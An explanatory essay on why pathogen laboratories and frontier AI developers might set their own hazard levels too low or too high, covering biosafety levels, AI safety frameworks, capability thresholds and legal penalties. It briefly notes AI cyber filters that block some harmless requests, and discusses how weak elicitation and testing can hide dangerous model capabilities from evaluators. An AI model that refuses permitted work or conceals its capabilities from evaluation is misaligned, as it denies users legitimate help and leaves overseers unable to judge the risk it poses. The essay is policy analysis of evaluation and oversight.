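# Incentives for Laboratories and AI Developers to Under-Classify Hazardous Work

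## How laboratories and AI developers assign their own hazard levels

Laboratories that handle pathogens and companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) largely decide how hazardous their own work is. A laboratory assigns each project to one of four biosafety levels. An AI developer compares each new model with thresholds for dangerous capabilities that the company itself has written. In both fields, a higher hazard level brings more expensive requirements, and the people who assign the level usually work for the organisation that must pay for them.

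People disagree about whether letting laboratories and AI developers assign their own hazard levels distorts the results. One view is that the burdens of a high level push self-assigned levels down. Another is that fear of blame, lawsuits and a damaged reputation pushes them up. A third is that the levels come out roughly right, but the pressure leads to the rules attached to them being rewritten. Incentives can only have an effect where someone has discretion, so it makes sense to start with who decides what, and in which order.

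### How a laboratory arrives at its level

Biologists use two scales that newcomers often confuse. A risk group ranks a microbe from 1 to 4 by the harm it can do. Group 1 microbes do not make healthy adults ill, and group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious. Group 3 microbes can kill, though a treatment or vaccine may exist. Group 4 microbes can kill, usually have no treatment, and may spread readily between people. A biosafety level (BSL) describes the room and the way people work in it.

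At BSL-1, people work on an open bench, as in a teaching laboratory. BSL-2 laboratories restrict access, and staff use a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker, for any step likely to produce a spray or aerosol. At BSL-3, all open handling of the agent happens in such a cabinet, air flows inward from the corridor and leaves without recirculating, and staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors. BSL-4 laboratories are in an isolated zone or a separate building, where staff wear full-body suits with a separate air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets.

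A pathogen's risk group informs the biosafety level but does not determine it. HIV is in risk group 3, but hospital laboratories handle blood samples that may contain it at BSL-2 because the virus does not normally travel through the air. Researchers who grow it in large, concentrated volumes move up to BSL-3. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) shows that risk also depends on the procedure for tuberculosis. The bacterium in a sealed culture exposes almost nobody, while breaking up a concentrated pellet of it with ultrasound is far riskier. Cena-Diez compared ten international, American and Spanish reference documents and found that all of them, openly or by implication, reject assigning the level automatically from the risk group.

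They rely instead on each institution's judgement, so two competent assessors can reach different levels for the same project. Cena-Diez proposes an eight-step protocol to reduce this variation and sets a target kappa of at least 0.60 for agreement between assessors. (Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) The trial across institutions that would measure this agreement has not yet taken place.

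In the United States, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, first assesses the risk and proposes a level. The institutional biosafety committee then makes its own assessment and either approves the proposed level or requires a stricter one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, requires the committee to have at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution, and bars members from ruling on their own projects. NIH decides on a short list of the riskiest experiments, and a separate federal programme registers and inspects laboratories that hold certain especially dangerous agents. For most other work, the committee makes the final decision. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft replacement for the present rules, keeps this order of review.

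The committee is independent of the investigator, but most of its members are the investigator's colleagues, and it relies on the investigator's description of the experiments. If an application leaves out a step that generates an aerosol, the committee assesses the project without accounting for that step.

Two other labels are separate from the biosafety levels. "Dual-use" research is work whose results somebody could readily use to cause harm. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and US policy classes it as dangerous if it makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have significant negative consequences for society. (A new federal policy on high-risk research followed in 2026.) Both labels bring extra review, but both depend first on the researcher noticing that a project may qualify. A pathogen project that nobody flags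 as dual-use never enters that review, although it still needs a biosafety level.

### How an AI developer arrives at its level

An AI developer's safety framework is a published policy that pairs dangerous abilities with safeguards. The developer picks a threat, such as help with making a biological weapon, and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that threat materially worse. Staff test new models against the threshold, and the framework calls for stronger protection against misuse and theft if a model reaches it.

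Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, modelled its scale loosely on the biosafety levels and called its steps AI Safety Levels (ASL). Under the versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the company could release a model under the ASL-2 standard only if the model was far enough below the thresholds. If the model had crossed one, the company first had to put ASL-3 safeguards in place and test again to confirm that nothing stronger was necessary. ASL-3 protections include classifiers (smaller AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), special access for trusted users, bounties for reporting ways round the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model.

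Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), relies less on numbered levels. Its central table lists each threshold with the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. "ASL-3" is still the name of a package of protections.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's 2026 system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) use the shorthand CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic means experts who number perhaps in the hundreds, and weapons with consequences at least as severe as those of COVID-19. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos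 5.1 (1 September 2026) places the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, with some acknowledged uncertainty.

The card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, shows the kind of evidence behind such a decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which participants used the model to work on difficult scientific scenarios. Thirteen of the 16 people on the scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic kept the model below CB-2. The blogger agreed with the result but wanted to know what higher number would have met the threshold.

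Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research differs in that it can apply to the company's rate of progress as well as to a single model. A model able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet it. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also meet it, if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double pace it would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

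In November 2026, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day later the company disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements look odd together but are compatible. Still, a reader who checked only the newest model's grade would have missed the more important one.

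OpenAI grades models High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. Roughly, a High model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one opens new routes. Under the cybersecurity definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a Critical model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

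OpenAI acts before it has a firm finding that a model has crossed a hazard threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, then an unreleased model, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Assigning the higher level because it cannot be ruled out is a precautionary designation. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* reported that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

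Anthropic and OpenAI both assign hazard levels internally. Under Anthropic's policy versions from 2024 to early 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the determination. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's policy history. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Outsiders contribute evidence. For instance, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 but did not set its grade.

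AI developers keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and version 3.4, effective from 8 July, appears to have been the newest in mid-November. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, but it does not appear to have published a finished replacement.

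### Two errors and four routes to a low level

Under-classification means assigning a hazard level lower than the evidence available at the time warrants, and over-classification means assigning a higher one. Suppose a committee approves BSL-2 for a newly isolated virus after a fair reading of the data, and a year later researchers show that the virus spreads through the air. The level was too low for the virus, but the committee did not under-classify it, because the evidence of airborne spread came later. A committee that overlooked published evidence of airborne spread would have under-classified the virus, even if nobody ever fell ill.

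"Available" has to include what a careful assessor could have found with ordinary effort. Otherwise, a developer could excuse any low grade by not looking. The line is hard to draw for AI because signs of a new ability may appear later than the ability itself. In its original prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. Zinner notes that Anthropic added in an amendment a week later that this had already happened.

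An organisation that wants a low hazard level, or drifts towards one, can assign it directly, define the work as outside the category, test weakly, or change what the level means.

The simplest way to under-classify work is to choose a lower hazard level. An investigator writes BSL-2 where BSL-3 fits better, or a developer declares that ambiguous results fall below the threshold. This can happen without anyone saying something false when the guidance leaves the judgment to the assessor, or when the developer hasn't specified a number that would decide the question.

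Laboratories and AI developers can avoid assigning a hazard level by defining their work as outside the category. The present NIH rules cover genetically modified material, so a study of an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them, although many institutions send such work to their committees anyway. A researcher who does not expect an experiment to make a virus more harmful has no gain-of-function project to report. Among AI developers, the boundary varies by company. OpenAI has a cyber threshold, while Anthropic's table covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems (ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend) and automated research, and its September system card puts the cyber tests in a separate section. Attributing a result to a different cause can also keep work outside a category. If Anthropic attributed a doubling of progress to extra computing power instead of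 automation, it would stay below its research threshold.

Weak testing yields a low hazard grade that the assessor may sincerely believe. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's full ability in a test. These included chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. The company thought a substantial underestimate unlikely and began to track such gaps. However, repeated attempts alone can matter a good deal. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Laboratories seldom run a trial to set a hazard level, so their nearest equivalent to weak testing is a risk assessment that relies on thin data about a modified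 strain.

An organization can change a hazard rating by redefining the level, even if it assesses the work honestly. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, explaining that the change would better track the threat of concern. That may be right, and bad definitions should be replaced. But from outside, a correction can look much like a convenient loosening, and readers need to compare the old and new wording to tell which it is. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions. A laboratory cannot rewrite the federal biosafety manual, but it can adopt "BSL-2+", an intermediate tier whose content has varied by institution. Cena-Diez's protocol is an attempt to define it.

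### Why errors are unequally visible

An accident may reveal that a hazard level was too low. If a technician falls ill, or investigators trace a cyberattack to a model, somebody will ask what level the work was assigned. Setting the level too high causes no such event. It leads to more expensive rooms, slower experiments or late products, and it stops some work from being done, so nobody can inspect what the results would have been.

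Accidents are a poor way to detect under-classification. If a hundred projects each ran one level too low, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an infection that the right level would have prevented, they would together cause an average of one such infection per decade. Someone counting accidents would see no sign of a problem in about nine years out of ten. Infections also happen in laboratories working at the correct level, so a single case is weak evidence that the work was under-classified until someone reconstructs what the assessor knew.

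The difference in visibility is probably smaller with AI. Some of the burden of caution falls on the public, who can complain about it. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that its cyber filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, will block some harmless requests. Harm from a model graded too low can also be harder to spot than a sick technician, because whoever misused the model has good reason to hide it.

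## The case that self-assigned levels are set too low

A laboratory or AI developer bears the burden of a higher hazard level as soon as it assigns one. If it assigns a level that is too low, it will probably face no consequences. Accidents are rare, and most of the damage they cause falls on other people. An organisation that weighed only its own gains and losses would therefore often pick a lower level than the public would want.

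### The choice as a calculation

Economists call a cost that lands on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. The argument from externalities is easiest to examine as a decision rule. The classifier, meaning the organisation that assigns the level, goes low when:

C − B > q × (d × P + h × S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of the higher level | $40 million |
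| B | Benefit of being seen to adopt it | $0 |
| q | Chance that the work belongs at the higher level | 0.4 |
| d | Chance that someone discovers a wrong low level | 0.1 |
| P | Penalty on discovery | $1 million |
| h | Chance that a wrong low level causes harm | 0.001 |
| S | Classifier's share of that harm | $1 billion |

The left side is what the classifier gives up by choosing the higher level, minus any gain in reputation or sales. The right side is its expected loss from choosing the lower level. It loses something only if the work belonged at the higher level, so q multiplies everything else on that side. It may then be penalized if someone discovers the error, or bear part of the harm the error causes. Only harm that the higher level would have prevented counts towards h.

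The values in the table are invented. They give an expected penalty of $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million) and an expected share of harm of $1 million (0.001 × $1 billion). Multiplying the $1.1 million total by 0.4 gives $440,000. The higher level costs far more, $40 million, so the classifier chooses the lower level.

Now suppose the harm to everyone were $200 billion. Replacing S with that figure makes the right side about $80 million, twice the $40 million cost of the higher level, so society would prefer to pay for it.

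With everything else fixed, the fine P would have to reach about $990 million before the classifier changed its choice. Dividing $40 million by 0.4 gives $100 million. The classifier's own share of the harm accounts for $1 million of that, so the expected fine has to account for the other $99 million. Because the classifier has only a one-in-ten chance of being fined, the fine itself has to be ten times as large. If discovery were certain, a fine of $99 million would be enough.

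More troublingly, the classifier in this example would choose the lower level even if it were certain that the work belonged at the higher one, because setting q to 1 raises the right side to only $1.1 million. Society would want the higher level whenever the chance that the work belonged there was above roughly 20 per cent.

A laboratory or developer that sees a 40 per cent chance that its work belongs at the higher level can honestly report that the lower level is more likely. Whether it has under-classified the work depends on how sure the rules require it to be. Anthropic used to require that an ASL-2 model be far enough below the threshold, and a model with a 40 per cent chance of having crossed it would surely have failed that requirement. The biosafety reference documents leave the required level of certainty to judgement, so a laboratory under pressure can settle for a weaker standard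 of proof without breaking any rule.

### Harm that falls on other people

Most of the argument rests on the gap between the harm that falls on whoever assigns the level and the total harm. In 2007, for example, poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, a laboratory site in southern England, led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that governments paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The fault was in the drains, so the outbreak is evidence about who bears the cost of an escape, but it doesn't show whether the site had chosen the wrong biosafety level.

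Even a laboratory that loses in court cannot pay more than it owns. Many universities self-insure, which works for ordinary accidents but leaves them "judgment-proof" against a catastrophe, as Farquhar and colleagues put it. If the $1 billion in the example were everything the institution had, it would stand to lose the same amount whether the total harm was $200 billion or $2 trillion.

The argument is weaker for ordinary pathogens. Historically, most of the risk in biological research has fallen on laboratory workers and the community around them, and Farquhar and colleagues think existing safety rules handle that risk well. An investigator who runs a tuberculosis project at too low a level may breathe in the bacterium herself, so she bears a large share of the harm. A technician infected with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic might recover, while the infection spreads and kills people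 in other countries. AI developers face little local risk from misuse, since the victims of a weapon made with a model's help are unlikely to work for the company that built the model.

### The chance of discovery

Accidents reveal few wrong levels, so the chance of discovering one depends heavily on testing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how likely a set of tests is to detect that AI systems have crossed a threshold.

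One model of AI testing measures danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and sets the threshold at 5. Each point on the scale has a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect abilities of that severity. The assessor's estimate of danger is the severity of the most severe ability detected so far. Once AI systems have reached the top of the scale, the probability that no test has detected an ability above the threshold is exp(−A), where A is the area under the sensitivity curve from 5 to 10.

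If sensitivity stays at 0.5, the area A is 2.5 (0.5 × 5) and the chance of a miss is about 0.08, consistent with the figure of just under 0.1 that Bova and colleagues give for the weaker of two steady testing programmes. If evaluators then run out of money for harder tests and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, A falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 0.4. If the threshold itself is in this less-tested range, the chance of a miss exceeds 0.8. Tests that detect the crossing may also do so late. The average delay in the weaker steady programme is 1.5 steps of AI progress, compared with 0.5 when sensitivity is four times as high.

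Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they explain that test sensitivities are hard to infer from real evaluations. Their model also contains no false alarms, so its tests can underestimate danger but never overestimate it. The model is therefore a good guide to how much danger weak testing could hide, but it can't be used to determine whether developers underestimate danger more often than they overestimate it.

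Their reasons for declining tests are more useful here. Competition rewards the developer that releases first, which shortens the time for testing and reduces investment in tests for the most severe abilities. They also list motivated reasoning, in which staff dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, often against a tight deadline. The model then gets a low grade even though the tests worked. The pressure has changed the classifier's estimate of q, and the classifier may not notice.

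Outside evaluators could raise the chance of discovery, but they lack uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that results often reveal little outside the specific settings of the test. Federal review in the United States is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part.

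According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. A developer with clean test results may therefore still have a dangerous model, and an outsider who suspects this may have no better test to prove it.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described these incentives in February 2026. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, for more advanced weapons or for automated research, it would have had to slow down or pause until it had far stronger safeguards. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time. He expected such a finding to do the company great damage (a very large C in the decision rule) and the public little good (a B close to zero), since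 competitors would carry on.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky felt similar pressure to declare that the company's safeguards were on track to be strong enough, but he wrote that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

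His account of the pressure is good evidence because he advised on the policy for a living and the admission reflected badly on his employer. However, he was defending a new policy, and distorted risk assessment was one of his reasons for wanting it. His reassurance about the outcomes is harder to rely on because he was judging decisions close to his own work, and people generally find a convenient conclusion reasonable once they have talked themselves into it.

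The pressure Karnofsky described grew with the level. He regarded robust protection against misuse under ASL-3 as an ambitious target that proved achievable, and the company put its ASL-3 protections in place. Higher thresholds required protection against state-backed thieves, which nobody knew how to provide quickly. If the decision rule is right, under-classification should be most common near the top of the scale, where a mistake would also do the most harm.

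Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic itself gave this incentive as a reason for the rewrite of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. They broadly accept the reasoning but doubt that the new arrangement removes the conflict of interest. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress ("grading its own homework", as they put it) and decides what to leave out of its published reports. When the new policy came out, independent review of those reports was mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

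Gallagher borrows the same comparison from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and adds that developers also write the standards they are judged by. She objects that the party with the most to gain from a release decides both what counts as safe enough and whether the model qualifies, though she does not accuse developers' staff of negligence. She cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who fund training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, is $1 million per violation, the same as the invented P above.

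Her preferred model is financial reporting. In the United States, an expert nonprofit board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so a listed company does not write the rules for its own accounts. She grants that legislators would be bad at writing technical standards for a field that changes this fast, and favours competing private bodies that the government would license and supervise.

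These criticisms establish a serious conflict of interest. Someone with no stake in the result would have to classify the same work to determine whether the self-assigned levels are wrong.

### Compulsory insurance

If people assign levels that are too low because they would bear too little of the harm, a government could make them bear more of it. Cotton-Barratt helped set out an early proposal to require liability insurance for laboratories that do dual-use research, and he and his co-authors developed it in the 2017 paper. Legislators would first make a laboratory liable for damage from its accidents even if nobody had been negligent. The laboratory would then have to buy insurance, and the premium would become part of the cost of its grant. An insurer with its own money at risk would estimate the danger, and reviewers would compare the project's scientific merit with its full cost to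 society.

In the invented example, an insurer that covered the whole $200 billion would need to charge about $80 million for the project at the low level, before its own expenses. The laboratory would then rather spend $40 million on the higher level. This assumes that the insurer reduces the premium for better containment, as Farquhar and colleagues hope insurers would, and that it can estimate the hazard without relying only on the investigator's description.

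It also assumes that somebody can cover the loss. For *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke asked a couple of leaders in reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers, whether they would cover gain-of-function research. They said they would, but only for losses too small to threaten their own survival. The survey was very small, but the figures Pielke cites support its result. COVID-19 caused an estimated $16 trillion in economic damage, while the whole reinsurance market had $638 billion of capital in 2022.

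Farquhar and colleagues accept that an insurance scheme would probably need a cap on liability, with regulators handling the most extreme risks. Their precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made American nuclear operators strictly liable and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Under a later version of the act, operators also share responsibility for more than $10 billion of further costs. In the invented example, a $10 billion cap would reduce the premium to $4 million, and the laboratory would again choose the low level. Only a cap above $100 billion would change that choice.

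Insurance can also encourage carelessness, because the insured party no longer pays for its mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues would counter this with a large deductible. They also worry that laboratories would hide accidents to avoid higher premiums, and suggest forbidding insurers from raising premiums after a report. This ban would protect reporting, but it would also stop premiums from reflecting how a laboratory has behaved.

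Misuse is harder to insure because, if terrorists drew on a published experiment, the courts might take years to decide whether the researchers were liable. For such cases, Farquhar and colleagues propose that a state-commissioned body estimate the expected harm of a type of research and charge laboratories in advance, so that nobody has to prove who caused a particular harm. However, interested parties would have reason to pressure the assessors, who would have no profit motive to resist. Since many of the threats in AI safety frameworks involve misuse, this scheme looks easier to extend to AI developers than insurance does.

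The 2017 paper found no functioning market for this kind of insurance. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has planned to bring researchers and insurers together to discuss standards, but that is still some way from a policy a laboratory could buy.

### What the decision rule leaves out

An incentive to under-classify does not prove that anyone has done so. Taken literally, the rule also predicts less caution than some developers have shown. The classifier in the example assigns a low level even when it knows the level should be higher, yet OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra before it was sure that the model was Critical. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security. Either the benefits of caution are larger than the example assumes, or the people involved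 care about things that it omits.

One omission from this argument is that people within an organisation have different interests. Members of a biosafety committee do not personally pay for a new laboratory, and they have professional standards to uphold. Farquhar and colleagues observe that grant reviewers often treat dual-use risk as a matter of personal or professional ethics, or of their field's reputation. British funders rely heavily on these norms. The norms can outweigh a financial motive, but they do not make people good at estimating small probabilities. Few applicants or grant reviewers specialise in risk assessment, so even a conscientious reviewer may approve a level that is too low.

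Staff can object, and they see the test results before outsiders do. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, in which employees warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release and feared that their leaders would put profit first. Some wanted new training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

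Staff who object also leave. In October, thezvi reported in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned over the company's safety culture, and that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. A public resignation makes outsiders more likely to scrutinize a low grade, but it also means the objector is no longer there when the company grades its next model.

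Fear for their own safety should also lead classifiers to assign higher levels. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed with him, according to CBS News. For people who believe this, the classifier's share of the harm includes their own lives. But h includes only the harm that assigning a higher level would prevent. Anthropic argues, in Williams and Freund's summary, that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that a company which slowed down alone might hand the lead to less responsible ones. An employee who accepts that argument can be very afraid of AI and still think that assigning the company's own model a higher level would do little to protect them.

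## The case that self-assigned levels are set too high

The people who approve a level have a reason to choose the stricter one when in doubt, because accidents reveal levels that were too low and nothing comparable reveals those that were too high. If enough of them do so, self-assigned levels will be too high.

An organisation saves money by assigning a low level, but the committee member or safety officer who signs the form gets none of that money and may be blamed if something goes wrong. On this argument, she has a reason to err towards a higher level.

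### Why a committee might resolve doubt upward

Suppose a committee member weighs only the consequences for herself, and not the $40 million that a stricter level might cost her employer. She values the trouble of insisting on the stricter level, mostly an argument with a colleague, at $500. She values the work and standing she would lose if blamed for an accident at $100,000. If a wrong low level has a 2 per cent chance of ending in blame, she expects to lose $2,000 by approving one. She will therefore ask for the stricter level whenever she sees more than a 25 per cent chance that the work belongs there ($500 ÷ $2,000). If the proper standard is "more likely than not", she over-classifies every project that she thinks has a 25 to 50 per cent chance of belonging at the stricter level.

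Investigators may set levels too high to protect themselves, much as doctors practicing what health economists call defensive medicine order unneeded scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. Laboratory review procedures also encourage higher levels, since a committee that disagrees with an investigator usually asks for a stricter one. An investigator may therefore propose the stricter level at the start to avoid a second round of paperwork.

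Committee members have also become easier to blame. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, NIH arranged to publish the membership of every registered biosafety committee from June 2025 and expects institutions to post their meeting minutes. A journalist investigating an infection can now learn who sat on the committee and perhaps what they discussed.

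The example's conclusion depends heavily on the 2 per cent chance of blame, however. If the chance were one in a thousand, the member would expect to lose only $100 by approving a wrong low level, and she would approve it even if she were certain that it was wrong. Laboratory accidents are rare enough that the lower figure may be closer to the truth. In that case, members would be defensively cautious only if they overestimated the risk of an accident or could get into trouble without one. Members also submit projects of their own, and may hesitate to burden a colleague who will soon review their work.

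There is little direct evidence that committees set levels too high. NIH describes its draft biosafety policy as "removing red tape for low-risk research", which suggests the agency thinks some low-risk work gets too much review. But NIH's own rules require much of that review, and a low-risk project can go through a tedious review and still be assigned the right level.

### What American investigators now have to sign

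Since July 2026, American researchers have risked serious trouble for a wrong classification even if no accident occurs. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July. Before applying for federal life-science funds, a principal investigator must decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, or neither, and attest to the answer in writing. The institution must then attest that the classification is correct, and a designated official must certify that the application is accurate and truthful.

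Research that could seriously harm society is labelled "dangerous" if it carries a substantial risk of one of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or infect new hosts. It is labelled "potential" if it could lead to one of them. The government will not fund "dangerous" work, and it may fund "potential" work only after an independent review body has examined the proposal.

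The same body may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year. An investigator whose work may have turned out to be dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report unanticipated dangerous research can cost both the investigator and the institution their current federal funding and make them ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years. This penalty could fall on a researcher who failed to recognise the danger in good faith. The policy also penalises anyone who deliberately files a false negative attestation, but it has no penalty for flagging a harmless project.

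CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the penalties are not automatic, since under the policy violators only "may" face them. The five-year ban is also not entirely new. It was already a possible penalty under the May 2025 executive order behind the policy, as the law firm Lathrop GPM told clients at the time. The new policy adds a signed statement for each proposal and a body that can check it.

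The policy also covers much more biology than its predecessors, which relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment. According to a notice to researchers at UCLA (2026), it applies to all biological agents used in life-science research. The definition of an agent includes any microorganism that can harm any living organism. Taken literally, that includes bacteriophages, because they kill bacteria. Changing which bacteria a phage can infect would then count as one of the seven outcomes ("altering the host range"). Most bacteriophage projects would fall outside the policy because they could not plausibly cause significant harm to society, but the investigator has to take responsibility for that judgement.

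The definitions give her limited help. Work "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not quantify "non-trivial" or "substantial risk". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a press summary from an association of environmental journalists, reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

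Universities probably have more reason than their investigators to choose the higher level in unclear cases. An agency may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by her university. A university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-science funds could lose $1 billion over five years if agencies imposed the maximum penalty on the whole institution. The official who certifies the application gains almost nothing from any single project, so she may well send doubtful ones for review.

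### False Claims Act exposure

Lawyers have concentrated on another threat, the False Claims Act, which punishes people who defraud the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Claims Act Enforcement Involving Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Programs* (2026), a violator pays three times the government's losses plus a civil penalty of $14,308 to $28,619. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. If a false attestation won a $2 million grant, and a court treated the whole grant as the government's loss, the institution could owe $6 million before penalties.

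Whoever brings the case must prove that the defendant made a false claim for payment, that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and that the falsehood was "material", meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The July policy is meant to settle materiality in advance. By 16 January 2027, agencies must include in every life-science award a clause in which the recipient confirms that compliance with the policy is material to payment.

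Keeping its leaders ignorant doesn't reliably protect a university. Thompson Grants' *Be Careful What Certifications You Sign (Even Those You Don’t Sign)* explains that courts can attribute junior employees' knowledge to the organisation, depending on how pervasive the problem is. If several people in a laboratory knew that a virus had become more transmissible, the university might have trouble claiming that it didn't know.

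*New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) advises institutions to treat each classification as a formal compliance decision and to document the scientific reasons for it. Baer leaves open how far the Act will reach, because the terms of each award will determine which attestations, invoices and progress reports count as statements of compliance.

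In December 2025, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million to settle a case over NIH grants that involved misrepresented and duplicated images in scientific papers. WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* (2025) reports that the whistleblower, a molecular biologist in Wales who searches published papers for errors, will receive over $2.6 million. The institute had disclosed further problems and cooperated, and it paid less than twice the government's claimed losses of more than $8.5 million.

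The case shows that a wrong attestation could come to light without an accident or an official audit, although it did not involve hazard levels. Researchers publish gain-of-function results too. A stranger who reads that a modified virus now infects a new host could have a financial reason to ask what the investigator attested before the experiment. In the decision rule, this raises d, the chance of discovery. Enforcement is also active. WilmerHale's *False Claims Act Year In Review* (2026) reports record recoveries under the Act of nearly $7 billion, more than double the total in each of the three previous years.

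Still, an honest mistake about a borderline virus would make a weak case. An investigator who consulted colleagues and recorded her reasons has hardly been reckless, even if auditors later disagree. The Supreme Court has also called the materiality test "demanding". As the Congressional Research Service explains, minor violations do not meet it, and an express clause like the one in the July policy helps the government's case but does not decide it. If the government knew of similar violations and kept paying, that would be strong evidence that they were not material.

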